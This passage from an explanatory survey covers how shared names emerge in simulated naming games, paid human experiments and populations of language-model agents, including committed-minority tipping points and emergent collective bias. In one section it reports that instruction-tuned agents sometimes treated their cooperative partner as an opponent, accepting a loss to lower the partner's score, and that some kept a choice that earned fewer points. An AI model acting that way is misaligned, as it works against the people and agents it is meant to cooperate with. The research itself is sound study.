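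*Collective predictive coding hypothesis* (Taniguchi, 2024) makes a much broader proposal, that a society uses language to do something similar to what neuroscience's predictive coding theory says the brain does. According to predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its internal picture of the world when it is wrong. In Taniguchi's account, each person perceives a small part of the world, and by proposing and accepting names, people build a shared system of symbols that helps all of them predict what they will perceive. He suggests that this is also why language models contain so much information about the world without having sensed it, since the text they learn from encodes what many people have perceived.

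The proofs show that agents following these rules would perform such an inference, but not that human languages formed this way. That depends partly on whether people accept names as the formula specifies.

### Do people accept names this way?

Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, put 20 people into ten pairs, with partners in separate rooms. Both partners sorted the same 15 colour patches into categories. They then took turns to propose one of five names for a patch, and the other pressed a button to accept or reject it. Each person made 45 such decisions with colours that were hard to separate and 45 with easier ones. The team used each person's sorting to estimate the acceptance probability *r* that the formula would give, and compared it with what the person did. The best-fitting line was

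chance of accepting = 0.51 × *r* + 0.48

People therefore accepted almost every name that had a high probability of acceptance under the formula, but also about half of those with a probability near zero. Overall, the formula predicted their decisions better than four alternatives, including a constant rate of acceptance. For six of the 20 people, though, its predictions were not significantly better than those of a constant rate. With the easy colours, seven people accepted almost every name.

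The estimated probabilities were also rarely between 0.2 and 0.8. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people more readily accept names that fit what they see, but it provides little evidence on whether they follow this particular ratio.

Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) later paired 69 people with computer agents in an online experiment, reported in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*. Each partner had only part of the information about the objects. Some agents followed the formula, some accepted every name, and some rejected every name. The pairs became better at categorising the objects. Agents that followed the formula arrived at names that reflected both partners' information significantly better than agents that rejected every name and so learned only from their own observations.

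After correcting for multiple comparisons, however, the team found no significant difference between agents that followed the formula and agents that accepted everything. Selective acceptance made a clear difference in the simulations, but its benefit with human partners has not been shown.

### Four rival models in one framework

The games in this section differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter. Spike and colleagues had the same difficulty with older models, so they rebuilt four of them in one simple framework. In the first model, agents receive a reward when they communicate successfully. The second is Steels's naming game. In the third, learners observe signals together with their meanings. Learners in the fourth do this too, but they choose the signal that they themselves would be most likely to understand correctly.

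In the shared framework, an agent's memory is a collection of tokens, each pairing one meaning with one signal. To name a meaning, the agent draws at random from its tokens for that meaning, and to learn, it adds a token. There were ten agents, five meanings and only five signals, so agents could easily end up using one signal for several meanings (homonymy). The team ran each version 10,000 times and called it reliable only if every run ended with an unambiguous signal for every meaning. None of the models was reliable in its simplest form. The team then added mechanisms one at a time and identified three requirements for reliability.

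**Agents must create and pass on referential information**, which is information about what a signal was meant to name. The team varied when hearers received it. Populations could succeed whether hearers learned the topic every time or only when they had guessed correctly, though they were slower when it was only after correct guesses. Showing hearers the topic before or after the signal made no difference, in line with Vogt and Coumans's first two games. Speakers did not need to know how hearers had interpreted a signal, except in versions where only speakers learned.

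**Something must work against ambiguity.** The team tested this on hearers that always knew the topic. Every run succeeded when these hearers deleted tokens that paired the same signal with other meanings, but deleting tokens that paired the same meaning with other signals was not enough. Agents that learned only from rewards did not need a separate rule, because ambiguous signals fail more often and so bring fewer rewards.

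**The population must lose some information.** Rewarded agents that never forgot anything did not reach a perfect system in any run, because tokens from the confused early exchanges counted as much as later ones. With a limit of 35 tokens per agent, every run succeeded. Gradually replacing old agents with new ones also worked, as did having hearers delete a token after a failure. When speakers deleted one too, most but not all runs succeeded.

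The same three requirements help to explain the games described so far.

| Game | How the hearer knows what was meant | What works against ambiguity | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking Heads | The speaker points after a failure | Lower scores for a word's other meanings | Pairings with low scores |
| Minimal naming game | Both agents know the object | A practically unlimited supply of words | Rival words, after a success |
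| Selfish game | It can only narrow the choice to five meanings | Comparing different occasions, which works slowly | Nothing, unless generations change |
| Metropolis–Hastings game | Both agents attend to the same object | Refusing names that fit badly | The old name, when the hearer accepts a new one |

The selfish game is weak on all three, and its agents never delete a count, which may partly explain why a change of generations helped so much. In the Metropolis–Hastings game, the hearer recomputes what names mean from the names it currently holds, so a name it has dropped for an object no longer has any influence. Letting agents refuse names probably reduces ambiguity, because a name that covers two kinds of object fits each of them less well than a narrower name would. In the digit experiment, agents that accepted every name kept confusing 4 with 9, while agents that could refuse names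 learned to separate them.

Spike and colleagues found these requirements by comparing working models, so there may be other ways to reach a shared vocabulary. They also warn that evidence for one mechanism does not rule out the others. The same applies to Taniguchi's hypothesis, since people could prefer fitting names and still form their vocabularies partly through correction or rewards.

### What two agents gain from attending to the same thing

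Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, examine why a shared name would be useful to agents that cannot see into each other's minds. Suppose the world contains four equally common kinds of object, and two agents always recognise them correctly. If each agent looks at its own randomly chosen object, the chance that both see the first kind is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. If they look at the same object, the chance is 1/4. Joint attention makes this match four times as likely, so what one agent perceives gives information about what the other perceives, and one name for each kind is enough to capture this connection.

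Real objects of the same kind differ, and two agents looking at an unusually dark apple will both tend to see it as dark. The model of the naming game ignores this correlation between the agents' perceptions within a kind, so it only approximates what joint attention provides. In a simulation with 256 objects of four kinds, two agents received different noisy measurements of each object. They recovered the four kinds better when they exchanged names under the acceptance rule than in the other conditions tested.

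All of this assumes two agents that already attend to the same object. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa state that their model does not explain how mutual awareness, shared goals or the intention to communicate arise. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) defends assuming joint attention on the grounds that human infants have it before their vocabulary starts to grow quickly. This is a good reason to assume it in a model of a child, but a child is surrounded by adults who already talk and want to be understood, and the first speakers of a language would not have had that help.

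The agents also can't choose whether to take part. In the Metropolis–Hastings game, the program goes through the objects one by one. For each object, the speaker has to propose a name and the hearer has to consider it, though the hearer can reject the name. *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) extends the game to concepts of emotion and still assumes that the agents attend to the same object in every interaction and that one of them always has to name it for the other.

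## People paid to agree on a name

Unlike simulated agents, people can get bored and leave, so a naming game with human players needs a way to keep them interested. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) paid players for matching one partner at a time, with nothing extra if the whole group agreed. The experiment could therefore test whether people arrive at a common name without aiming for one.

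### One face, three networks

Over 140 days, 510 people responded to email advertisements, signed up on a website, and came back at a set time to play. A program randomly assigned each person to a group and showed everyone the same picture of a face for the whole game. In each round it paired the players, and both had 20 seconds to type a name for the face without seeing what the other typed. The screen then showed them the name their partner had typed, whether the two names matched, and how much they had earned so far.

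A match earned each player 50 cents and a mismatch cost each 25 cents, though nobody's total could fall below zero. A player with some money made a profit on average if more than a third of rounds ended in a match. An empty box counted as a failure for both players, so players could not do better by leaving it blank than by guessing.

Most groups had 24 or 48 members and played about 25 or 30 rounds. One group had 96 members and played 40 rounds. The groups also differed in who could meet. Some formed a ring, in which players met only the two people on either side of them. Others formed a random network, in which each player had four partners scattered around the group. In fully mixed groups, anyone could meet anyone. The players didn't know how their group was arranged, how many people were in it, or which of them they were facing in a given round.

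| Who could meet | Rounds with each partner (groups of 24) | Matches by the end (groups of 24) | Players using the leading name (average, all sizes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four nearest on a ring | about 6 | at most 75% | 30% |
| Four at random | about 6 | at most 75% | 33% |
| Anyone | about 1 | 100% | 96% |

Players on a ring did well at first, and in some groups half the pairs were matching by round 4. But this early success kept the group divided. If a few neighbours settle on "Sarah" while players further along settle on "Emily", most players in each patch keep earning money from one another, and only those at the border have a reason to switch. Simulations on lattices had produced the same patches. The random networks also split into groups with competing names, because players there also kept meeting the same four people.

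In the fully mixed groups, most early rounds failed because partners kept changing. But each failure showed both players another name, and no part of the group could settle on a separate name of its own. As in the simulations, a name with a small lead matched more often and so gained more users. In groups of 24, the leading name had passed 60 per cent by round 12, and everyone was using it between rounds 20 and 22. The group of 96 took about as long, though nobody in it could have met even half of the others.

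The divided groups might have agreed eventually. In Centola and Baronchelli's simulations of 48 agents, a random network took about 180 rounds to agree and a ring took more than 1,000, far more than volunteers could be expected to play.

The players in each group of 24 tried between 30 and 83 different names, so they probably didn't all start with the same one in mind, such as that of a celebrity in the news. In two further groups, players had to choose from ten popular girls' names, listed in a different random order for each player, and the results were much the same.

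### How closely people followed the model

Unlike a naming game, the experiment had no speaker or hearer. Both players proposed a name at the same time, and each saw the other's proposal. Baronchelli calls it the "Name Game" in *The Naming Game model (some pointers)* to mark the difference.

Centola and Baronchelli checked each choice against the minimal game's rules. They used each player's successes and failures to work out which names would still be in that player's inventory, and found that 95 per cent of choices were among them. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a player who had seen ten names without a match could pick any of them, and once a group agreed, nearly every choice fitted. The result does show that players seldom invented new names late in the game or went back to names the model would have deleted.

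In *Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions*, Priniski, Linford and colleagues (2026) repeated the face-naming game in 12 new groups of 20 or 50 people, each playing 40 rounds. They gave a $10 bonus to the players with the most points instead of paying for every match. Fully mixed groups again agreed faster than rings, but the naming-game model consistently predicted faster agreement than the players achieved. Priniski and colleagues attributed this to prior knowledge, since people keep trying their own ideas while the model's agents only reuse words from earlier rounds.

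Other groups wrote hashtags for a text about the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. These groups took longer to agree, and being fully mixed helped them less. By the end, about 80 per cent of players in the face-naming game were repeating an earlier answer, against about 50 per cent in the hashtag game. Any name will do for a stranger's face, but "#Tsunami" and "#Nuclear" refer to different parts of a story, and people have views about which part matters. The minimal naming game therefore suits choices that are arbitrary in Lewis's sense.

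### What the players brought with them

The experiment supports the model's main result, that a group can reach consensus without anyone trying to. In a survey after the game, every respondent from the fully mixed groups could report the winning name, but none knew how many people were using it. Their estimates of the group's size were no better than those of players on a ring.

The experiment does not tell us how communication began. The players could read the instructions, knew that people have names, and could choose from all the names in their language. The website showed both partners the same face, so they did not have to establish joint attention themselves, and the feedback was never wrong. Payment was the communicative drive. It gave the players a reason to match names, which simulated agents lack, but the experimenters supplied that reason just as a modeller supplies a rule.

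The players also had nothing to communicate about, because the game had only one face and a name could not help a partner pick it out. They only had to make the same choice, like the two friends choosing a restaurant.

In other experiments, players have had to use words or signs to complete a task. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (2021), Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola showed a speaker and a hearer the same three unfamiliar shapes. The speaker typed a label of up to six characters for one of them, and both earned 10 cents if the hearer chose the right shape. *The Emergence of Consensus*, a 2017 review, describes an experiment by Galantucci in which pairs had to meet in one of several rooms on a screen. They could not write, so they built up a set of signs using a trackpad. Galantucci's experiment is closer to the start of a language,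 though both players already knew what a sign was for.

### The 10 per cent threshold

Once a group shares a name, nobody gains by changing it alone. A committed minority, whose members use another word whatever they hear, can still make the group switch. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, calculated how large that minority has to be in the two-word naming game.

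A share *p* of their agents always says A, and all the others start with only B. As before, let *a* and *b* be the shares of ordinary agents that hold only A or only B, and *c* the share that hold both. The shares change at these rates:

change in *a* = −*ab* + *c*² + *ac* + 1.5*pc*

change in *b* = −*ab* + *c*² + *bc* − *pb*

Only the terms with *p* are new. When a committed agent speaks to a B agent, the B agent learns A and holds both words, which gives −*pb*. An agent with both words drops B when a committed agent speaks to it, and also when it speaks to a committed agent and says A, which it does half the time. Together these give 1.5*pc*.

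If *p* is small, the B agents win back agents with both words as fast as the committed minority recruits them, and B remains the main word. Above *p* = 0.09789, or just under 10 per cent, this balance is impossible and B disappears. At that threshold, 65 per cent of the population still hold only B and 16 per cent hold both words.

A finite population always ends up with A, because committed agents prevent it from settling permanently on B. The waiting time grows exponentially with population size N below the threshold, but only as ln N above it. In RPI's press release *Minority Rules* (2011), Boleslaw Szymanski, one of the researchers, compared the wait below 10 per cent to the age of the universe, and the sudden change above it to that year's uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt. But the paper contained only equations and simulations, and the agents in its model risk nothing by changing a word.

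Later theoretical work also found a threshold, but its size was less definite. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, added two adjustable parameters to the rules and still found a critical size for the minority. According to *The Emergence of Consensus*, the critical size is anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent when individuals differ in how committed they are.

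### Testing a minority on people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues put 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30. Players again had to name a face, but now they earned 10 cents for each match and lost 10 cents for each mismatch. Once a group had agreed on a name, confederates (players secretly following the researchers' instructions) all began typing a different one, such as "Mary", and kept to it. The other players could not tell who the confederates were.

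Five of the groups had a minority of less than 25 per cent, the largest being 21 per cent. All five kept the old name, and by the last round an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new one. The other five had minorities of 25 to 31 per cent, and in all of them most ordinary players switched. With minorities of 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the ordinary players switched. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and most ordinary players switched only in the group with the extra confederate.

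These results count against the 10 per cent figure, at least for people in this game. A lack of time is unlikely to explain the failures, because Xie and colleagues' equations predict that a minority of 20 per cent will win over most of the others within about 20 rounds, and the experimental runs lasted 45 rounds on average.

### Why the two figures differ

In the naming game, a B agent needs to hear A only once to hold both words, and it is then equally likely to say either. People who have been earning money with a name are harder to sway. In the paper's supplementary materials, Centola and colleagues explain that they kept the pairwise meetings but had each agent say the word it had heard most often in its last *M* exchanges as hearer. With *M* at about 12, an estimate based on data from earlier games on the same website, the threshold in their simulations was 24.2 per cent.

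Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, derived the threshold exactly. Let *C* be the committed share and *r* the share of all spoken words that are A. An ordinary agent says A if most of its last *M* words were A, with a coin toss to settle ties. Call the probability of this Φ(*r*). The population is in balance when

*r* = *C* + (1 − *C*) × Φ(*r*)

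With *M* = 12 and a minority of 10 per cent, an agent hears A about once in 12 exchanges. At the start, the chance that A outweighs B in its memory is about 3 in 10,000, so the minority makes almost no converts. With a minority of 25 per cent, the chance is about 3 in 100. The few agents who switch also say A, which raises everyone else's chance of switching, and the process has no stable point before B is gone.

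The formula gives very different thresholds for different memories. The figure for 100 exchanges comes from the 2018 team's simulations.

| Exchanges an agent remembers | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Any above zero |
| 3 or 4 | 11% |
| 11 or 12 | 24% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 100 | 40% |
| Unlimited | Approaches 50% |

The gap between 10 and 25 per cent thus comes largely from how readily an individual switches. The 2018 model has some support, because the team estimated the memory length from earlier data and the new groups tipped at about the point it predicted. But it still gets about one choice in five wrong. It is also in some tension with Centola and Baronchelli's 2015 conclusion that players rely more on their recent successes than on their history of past plays. People may well drop rival names quickly while a group is still looking for one, and become harder to move once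 they have a name that earns them money.

### How general is 25 per cent?

The experiment had only ten groups, and none had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent. Under the model, the tipping point in runs this short could fall anywhere from 20 to 30 per cent. Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25 per cent to be a universal value. Their players valued the old name only for what it earned them, whereas people often care about the habits a minority wants to change. In their simulations, a minority of less than 10 per cent was enough to replace the old word when the new one paid twice as much.

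Guilbeault and colleagues ran a further test with meaningful labels. Players in their earlier groups had often called certain shapes "crab", while "sumo" was rare. In six new groups of 24, confederates made up 37 per cent and used "sumo" for those shapes, and "sumo" beat "crab" in all six. Because the minority was so large, the result does little to show where the threshold lies, but the minority could evidently overcome a label that people were more likely to think of themselves.

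*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20 to 30 per cent as the typical threshold in this line of research, varying with the network and with how people think. The threshold can also depend on the word. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), some words took a larger minority of language models to overturn than others.

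## Language models told to match each other's words

Centola and Baronchelli paid people to match names. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can't be paid, but an experimenter can tell it in writing that it is playing for points. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) did this with populations of models in *The Dynamics of Social Conventions in LLM populations*. The final version, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, came out in May 2025. Within weeks, two critics objected that the models might only be repeating text about such games from their training data.

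### What each agent reads

An agent in this experiment consists of a language model and a record of its latest episodes. For each episode, a program picks two agents at random and sends each a prompt, the text the model responds to. The prompt describes a 100-round "partnership game" between Player 1 and Player 2, who each pick a name from a list at the same time. Both get 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each player's goal is to maximise its own points. After these rules, the prompt lists the agent's last five episodes, with both players' choices and the payoff, and the agent's total score over them. The model then has to say which name Player 1 should pick.

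The "names" were single letters that did not refer to any object. As in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment, the agents had no speaker or hearer roles, and success depended only on whether their choices matched. The program shuffled the list of letters for each agent in every episode so that position in the list would not favor any letter.

Most populations had 24 agents and a pool of ten letters. All the agents in a population ran the same model, either the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models are now several generations old.

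Nothing in the prompt indicates that there is a population. An agent that has met five different partners sees five rounds against a single Player 2, who may seem to change letters erratically. The model is told to think step by step but to give its answer before its reason, and the team capped each response at six tokens (words or pieces of words). The models therefore chose without writing out any reasoning first.

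To check that the models could follow the prompt, the team asked them about the rules, the order of past events and the scores. Their accuracy was nearly always above 80 per cent. Llama 2 did worse when it had to count how often a player had made a choice.

### One agent, three episodes

Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 responds to different records when it can choose only between the letters Q and M. The table follows one agent through an invented sequence of choices, using the percentages they measured.

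| Episode | Record in the prompt (own letter, partner's letter) | Chance of choosing M | Agent | Partner | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | 51% | Q | M | −50 |
| 2 | Q, M | 95% | M | Q | −100 |
| 3 | Q, M; then M, Q | 55% | M | M | 0 |

The model itself does not change during the game. Its lexicon changes only through the record, which gains a line after each episode and, from the sixth episode on, also loses its oldest line. Unlike an agent in the minimal naming game, the model deletes nothing when it succeeds, so its failures stay in the record until they are five episodes old.

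In their second episode, agents that had matched chose the same letter again 99.4 per cent of the time, and agents that had failed to match switched 97.3 per cent of the time. With two letters, both habits mean choosing whatever the last partner chose. If agents did only this, a population that started with twelve agents on each letter would never agree, because an agent that chose Q and a partner that chose M would swap letters and leave the totals unchanged. Whether the group agrees must therefore depend on small departures from this rule and on what the models do with longer records.

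### How fast the populations agreed

With all four models, the population came to share one letter. A population round was 24 episodes, so each agent played twice per round on average. Three of the models had a shared letter by round 15, after about 30 episodes per agent, and Llama 2 took longer. Centola and Baronchelli's groups of 24 people had needed only 20 to 22 games per person.

The minimal naming game with ten words produced a similar curve. Populations of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, in about as many rounds as smaller populations. Populations choosing from all 26 letters agreed too.

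### Which letter won

When Llama 3 populations could choose from the whole alphabet, they systematically settled on A, because single agents overwhelmingly picked A in their first episode, before any interaction. With the ten-letter pool, which excluded A, populations still settled on some letters much more often than others, and the favoured letters differed between models.

To find out whether these favourites came from the individual agents, the team measured individual and collective preferences separately. For the individual preference, they gave a model an empty record thousands of times, counted its choices, and used a statistical test to check whether the counts differed from an even split by more than chance would explain. For the collective preference, they ran populations repeatedly and counted how often each letter won. A collective bias is a population's tendency to settle on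 some words more often than its members' separate preferences predict.

In the ten-letter game, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 showed a significant preference in their first choices, but Claude and Llama 2 did not. The clearest comparison is the game with only Q and M, where all four models' first choices were close to even.

| Model | First choices that were M | Runs that ended in M, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
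| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |

Llama 3 is the most striking case, since its agents chose M slightly less often than Q at the start and M still won every time. The evidence for Claude is much weaker, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about one time in twelve. Among Llama 3's other pairs of names, X beat Y and "Alice" beat "Bob" in all 40 runs, but F beat J in only 24, which could easily happen by chance.

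The bias also appeared when the team rewrote the prompt as a narrative or as bullet points, and when they replaced the letters with random six-character strings that Llama 3 had no initial preference between.

### How unbiased beginners produce a bias

Llama 3.1's measured choices show that M's advantage appears in the third episode. In the second episode, M's share is still close to even, at 48.7 per cent averaged over the four possible records. In the third, it is 56.3 per cent, averaged over the eight records that agents are likely to have by then.

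Nearly four fifths of M's lead in the third episode comes from a difference in how agents behave after failing with both letters. The agent in the table, which began with Q, switched to M and failed again, stays with M 55 per cent of the time. An agent that began with M, switched to Q and failed again stays with Q only 15 per cent of the time. A model that treated the letters alike would stay equally often in both cases.

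The population then amplifies it. Agents that have completed a few episodes favour M, so their partners encounter M more often and are more likely to match on it. Those matches enter the agents' records and lead them to choose M again.

"Unbiased" here means showing no preference when the record is empty. How a model responds to a given record is fixed, so a researcher could detect the preference for M by giving a single agent the right pair of records. But it is hard to predict from a single agent which records will come up in a population and how their effects will add up. Llama 3.1's choices in the second episode would even suggest a narrow win for Q.

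### Committed minorities of language models

The team next tested how many agents it takes to switch a population from one letter to another. They filled every agent's record with successes on either M or Q, then committed some agents to the other letter. They counted a takeover as complete when 95 per cent of recent episodes succeeded. The table shows the smallest committed groups that achieved a takeover.

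| Model | Agents in the population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

M was harder to overturn than Q in all three Llama models, which fits M's success in the earlier runs. In Claude populations, which had the weakest collective bias, overturning M took the same number of committed agents as overturning Q. Llama 3.1 populations that started on Q switched to M without any committed agents, even though every agent's record contained only successes with Q.

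Only Claude's figure is near the 25 per cent that Centola and colleagues found in people. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three episodes instead of five and the team ran each Llama 3 test three times instead of ten. For the other models, the minority had to win within 30 population rounds, and a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

Llama 2's result is odd because its agents were told to maximise their points. With 15 agents committed to Q, each of the other nine would meet one of them in about two out of three episodes, so an agent that switched to Q would match its partner at least that often. Yet 15 were evidently too few to make the rest switch reliably, so these agents kept a letter that earned them fewer points.

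### The objection that the models already know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections to the claim that conventions had arisen spontaneously. One was that the team's code included the minimal naming game's deletion rule, which they argued makes further matches on the same word more likely by construction. If so, a model picking the word again is a trivial result.

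This objection seems to concern the wrong part of the code. According to the notes in *AI-norms*, Barrie's online copy of the team's programs, the file in question generates data for the theoretical naming game used as a comparison. Ashery and colleagues do not describe a word list for the language models, only a record of both failures and successes. They did not make this point in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. Instead, they defended the deletion rule as a standard part of the naming game and argued that the open question is how agreement within pairs becomes agreement across a group.

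An experiment that did include deletion gives that defence some support. De Nobili and colleagues let language models decide whether a hearer had recognised a word. At the least random setting, 150 agents running one small model, Phi-3, still had no common word after 175,000 episodes. Extrapolation from earlier simulations suggests that the ordinary game would need only about 2,400. The agents held more than 30 words each because the model so often failed to trigger the deletion. The prompt's wording may partly explain this, since it asked whether to add the word to the list instead of asking directly whether the word was already there. But a deletion rule doesn't guarantee quick agreement by itself.

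The other, more serious objection is data leakage, which occurs when a model's training data contains the test material. The training data of language models very probably includes texts about coordination games, and perhaps about the naming game itself. If so, the models could be reproducing published results when they agree, and an observer who saw only the outcome could not tell.

Barrie and Törnberg tested this by showing the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asking what the setup reminded them of, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the final outcome. GPT-4.1, for example, predicted that the players would quickly settle on one action but did not identify the game by name.

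The critics think disguising the letters would not help, because a model could still recognise the structure of the game. They would find the evidence more convincing if it came from a game that no model could have read about, or from models whose training data the researchers control. They also suggest looking inside a model for signs that it recognises the scenario, though they note that the methods for doing this are far from settled.

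### What the reply answers

In their reply, Ashery and colleagues examined what the models meant by "globally". GPT-4.1 had described two players who find a common choice and then "lock in", so the team asked eight models, five times each, whether they were facing one player or a whole population. They always answered one player. Locking in after a first match would keep the group divided, so the reply is right that recalled advice about two-player games cannot explain agreement among 24 agents. It does not rule out that the models recalled a more flexible strategy for dealing with one partner. The team accepts that preferring a successful letter could come from prior knowledge, and considers it a natural response to the prompt.

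A further argument is that recognising the game would not tell an agent which letter to choose, because the payoffs treat all letters alike. This is right about the literature on coordination games, which gives no reason to favour M over Q. But the prompt doesn't favour either letter, so M's advantage must still come from the models and therefore, in a broader sense, from their training.

The reply also uses the committed minorities as evidence, on the grounds that agents following a script towards a fixed letter would ignore a minority, and agents that had learned to keep a winning letter should not give it up. The first point holds, but the second is weaker, because an agent that had read that one should match one's partner would also reconsider when its partners kept choosing something else. The minorities also matched the human experiments less closely than the reply suggests, since they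 ranged from zero to 67 per cent.

Llama 3.1's switch away from Q is better evidence. Its agents abandoned the letter even though it had worked in every episode they could see, which is the opposite of what most models advised when Barrie and Törnberg asked them. The agents were not following the textbook strategy, and their switch looks more like a quirk in how the model responds to particular letters.

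Ashery and colleagues add that a model may recognise a game and still take the prompt literally, without drawing on what it has read. They admit that this is hard to test, but it does expose a gap in the critics' method. A model's answers to questions about a game show what it can retrieve when asked, but the agents in the experiment had to name a letter straight away and may not have drawn on that knowledge.

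Evidence from other games is mixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Language models playing it behave neither like typical people nor like players who know the game's lesson. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a split of some money and the other can refuse it, leaving both with nothing. When the team informally questioned models about it in 2024, most gave answers that attributed their choices to the published research. Ashery and colleagues say they chose a game with interchangeable options partly to limit this problem.

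The critics are therefore right that this experiment cannot show how agents that knew nothing about coordination games would behave. "Spontaneous" can only mean that no central authority picked the letter and nobody rewarded the group for agreeing. The team is right that recall of published findings does not explain which letter wins or how large a minority is needed to replace it. People also bring knowledge to such experiments, and nobody concludes that their agreements are unreal. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

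### An instruction in place of a motive

In this experiment, the drive to communicate comes from an instruction to maximise points, which an agent can earn only by matching its partner. As in the simulations, a scheduler picks the players, so no agent can sit out an episode. The points cannot be exchanged for anything and do not change the model. They affect its behaviour only to the extent that it responds to text about points as a person who wanted them might.

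The team also tested a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, using two random strings as names. After a match on one of the strings, this version chose it again only 47 per cent of the time, while the tuned model almost always repeated a letter that had matched. The untuned version still developed a preference. It started out choosing the two strings equally often, but in its second episode it chose the other string 63 per cent of the time. The bias can therefore arise without instruction tuning, but the tuning probably contributes a good deal to the tendency to repeat a successful name.

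Even tuned models did not always act on the incentive. Ashery and colleagues report that agents often treated their partner as an opponent, and occasionally accepted a loss to lower the partner's score. This is odd because both players always receive the same payoff. The instruction guarantees that matching is rewarded, but whether an agent acts accordingly depends on the model's training.

The prompt also doesn't determine whether the group agrees. Copying the last partner and keeping the first letter that succeeds are both sensible responses to a prompt about a single partner, but neither would bring a whole population to agree on one letter. Nor does the prompt determine which letter the group adopts, since any letter would earn the same points.

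*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) similarly distinguishes maintaining a convention from having a reason to form one. Anagnou and Salge define an agent's stake as whatever it acts as if it cares about, and observe that the researchers in this experiment "loaded" the stake through the prompt. The results show that language models can sustain a convention once they have a stake in it, but they don't show what the models would agree on for reasons of their own. Experiments that pay people have the same limitation, but researchers already know a good deal about what people care about outside the laboratory.

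They call a shared habit a norm only if the agents sustain it by affecting one another's stakes and similar populations could end up with different habits. They judge that the ten-letter game meets this definition, though the collective bias makes the case weak. By the same standard, it is doubtful that Llama 3's agreement on M in the two-letter game is a norm. A population placed on Q stays there, but none of the 40 runs from an empty start reached Q. The agreement on M is still arbitrary in Lewis's sense, because agreeing on Q would have earned just as many points.

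Anagnou and Salge propose testing what stakes the models themselves bring by matching experiments with and without an explicit payoff, and by comparing models before and after instruction tuning. The agents would also need real partners who can reward or penalise them. The researchers would have to judge the agents by their choices, because a model may apologise for breaking a norm and then break it again.

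## Which word large populations of language models choose

Ashery and colleagues mostly ran 24 agents at a time, because every choice takes a call to a language model. A follow-up by the same group, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), describes a way to simulate thousands. The agents had the same prompt, points for matching and memory of five episodes, but chose between only two words. In most cases, the same word won every time once the population was large enough.

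### Replacing the model with a table

An agent's choice in this game depends only on its record. Each remembered episode has four possible forms, because the agent and its partner each chose one of two words. A record of up to five episodes can therefore take 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 forms. The team showed a model each of these records and noted the scores it gave the two words as its next piece of text. They converted the scores into probabilities and stored them in a table. A simulated agent looks up its record in the table and draws a word with the stored probability.

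Ten population rounds with 10,000 agents (100,000 episodes) would take 200,000 calls to a model, but the table needs filling only once.

The team made tables for four models: Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), OpenAI's GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. All agents in a population used the same table. The team took the eleven word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "short" and "tall", from a test for stereotypes because it wanted words likely to produce a bias. The words don't refer to anything in the game, so a population's choice of "gay" over "straight" is not a judgement about people.

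To check the method, the team compared a table for Phi-4 with 1,000 actual answers to each of 64 records. Four of the 64 differed significantly, and about three would do so by chance. The team also ran real populations of Phi-4 on two word pairs and of Llama on one, and the words won in nearly the same proportions as in the simulations. Both checks support the method, but the population check did not include GPT-4o or QwQ.

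### Groups that depart from their members

The team first ran populations of 24 agents, 1,000 times for each model and word pair, and compared the winning words with those that single agents chose before any interaction. With Llama and GPT-4o, interaction strengthened an existing preference for "Mexican" over "American", produced a preference for "African" over "White" in agents that had started neutral, and reversed a preference for "straight", so that "gay" won more often.

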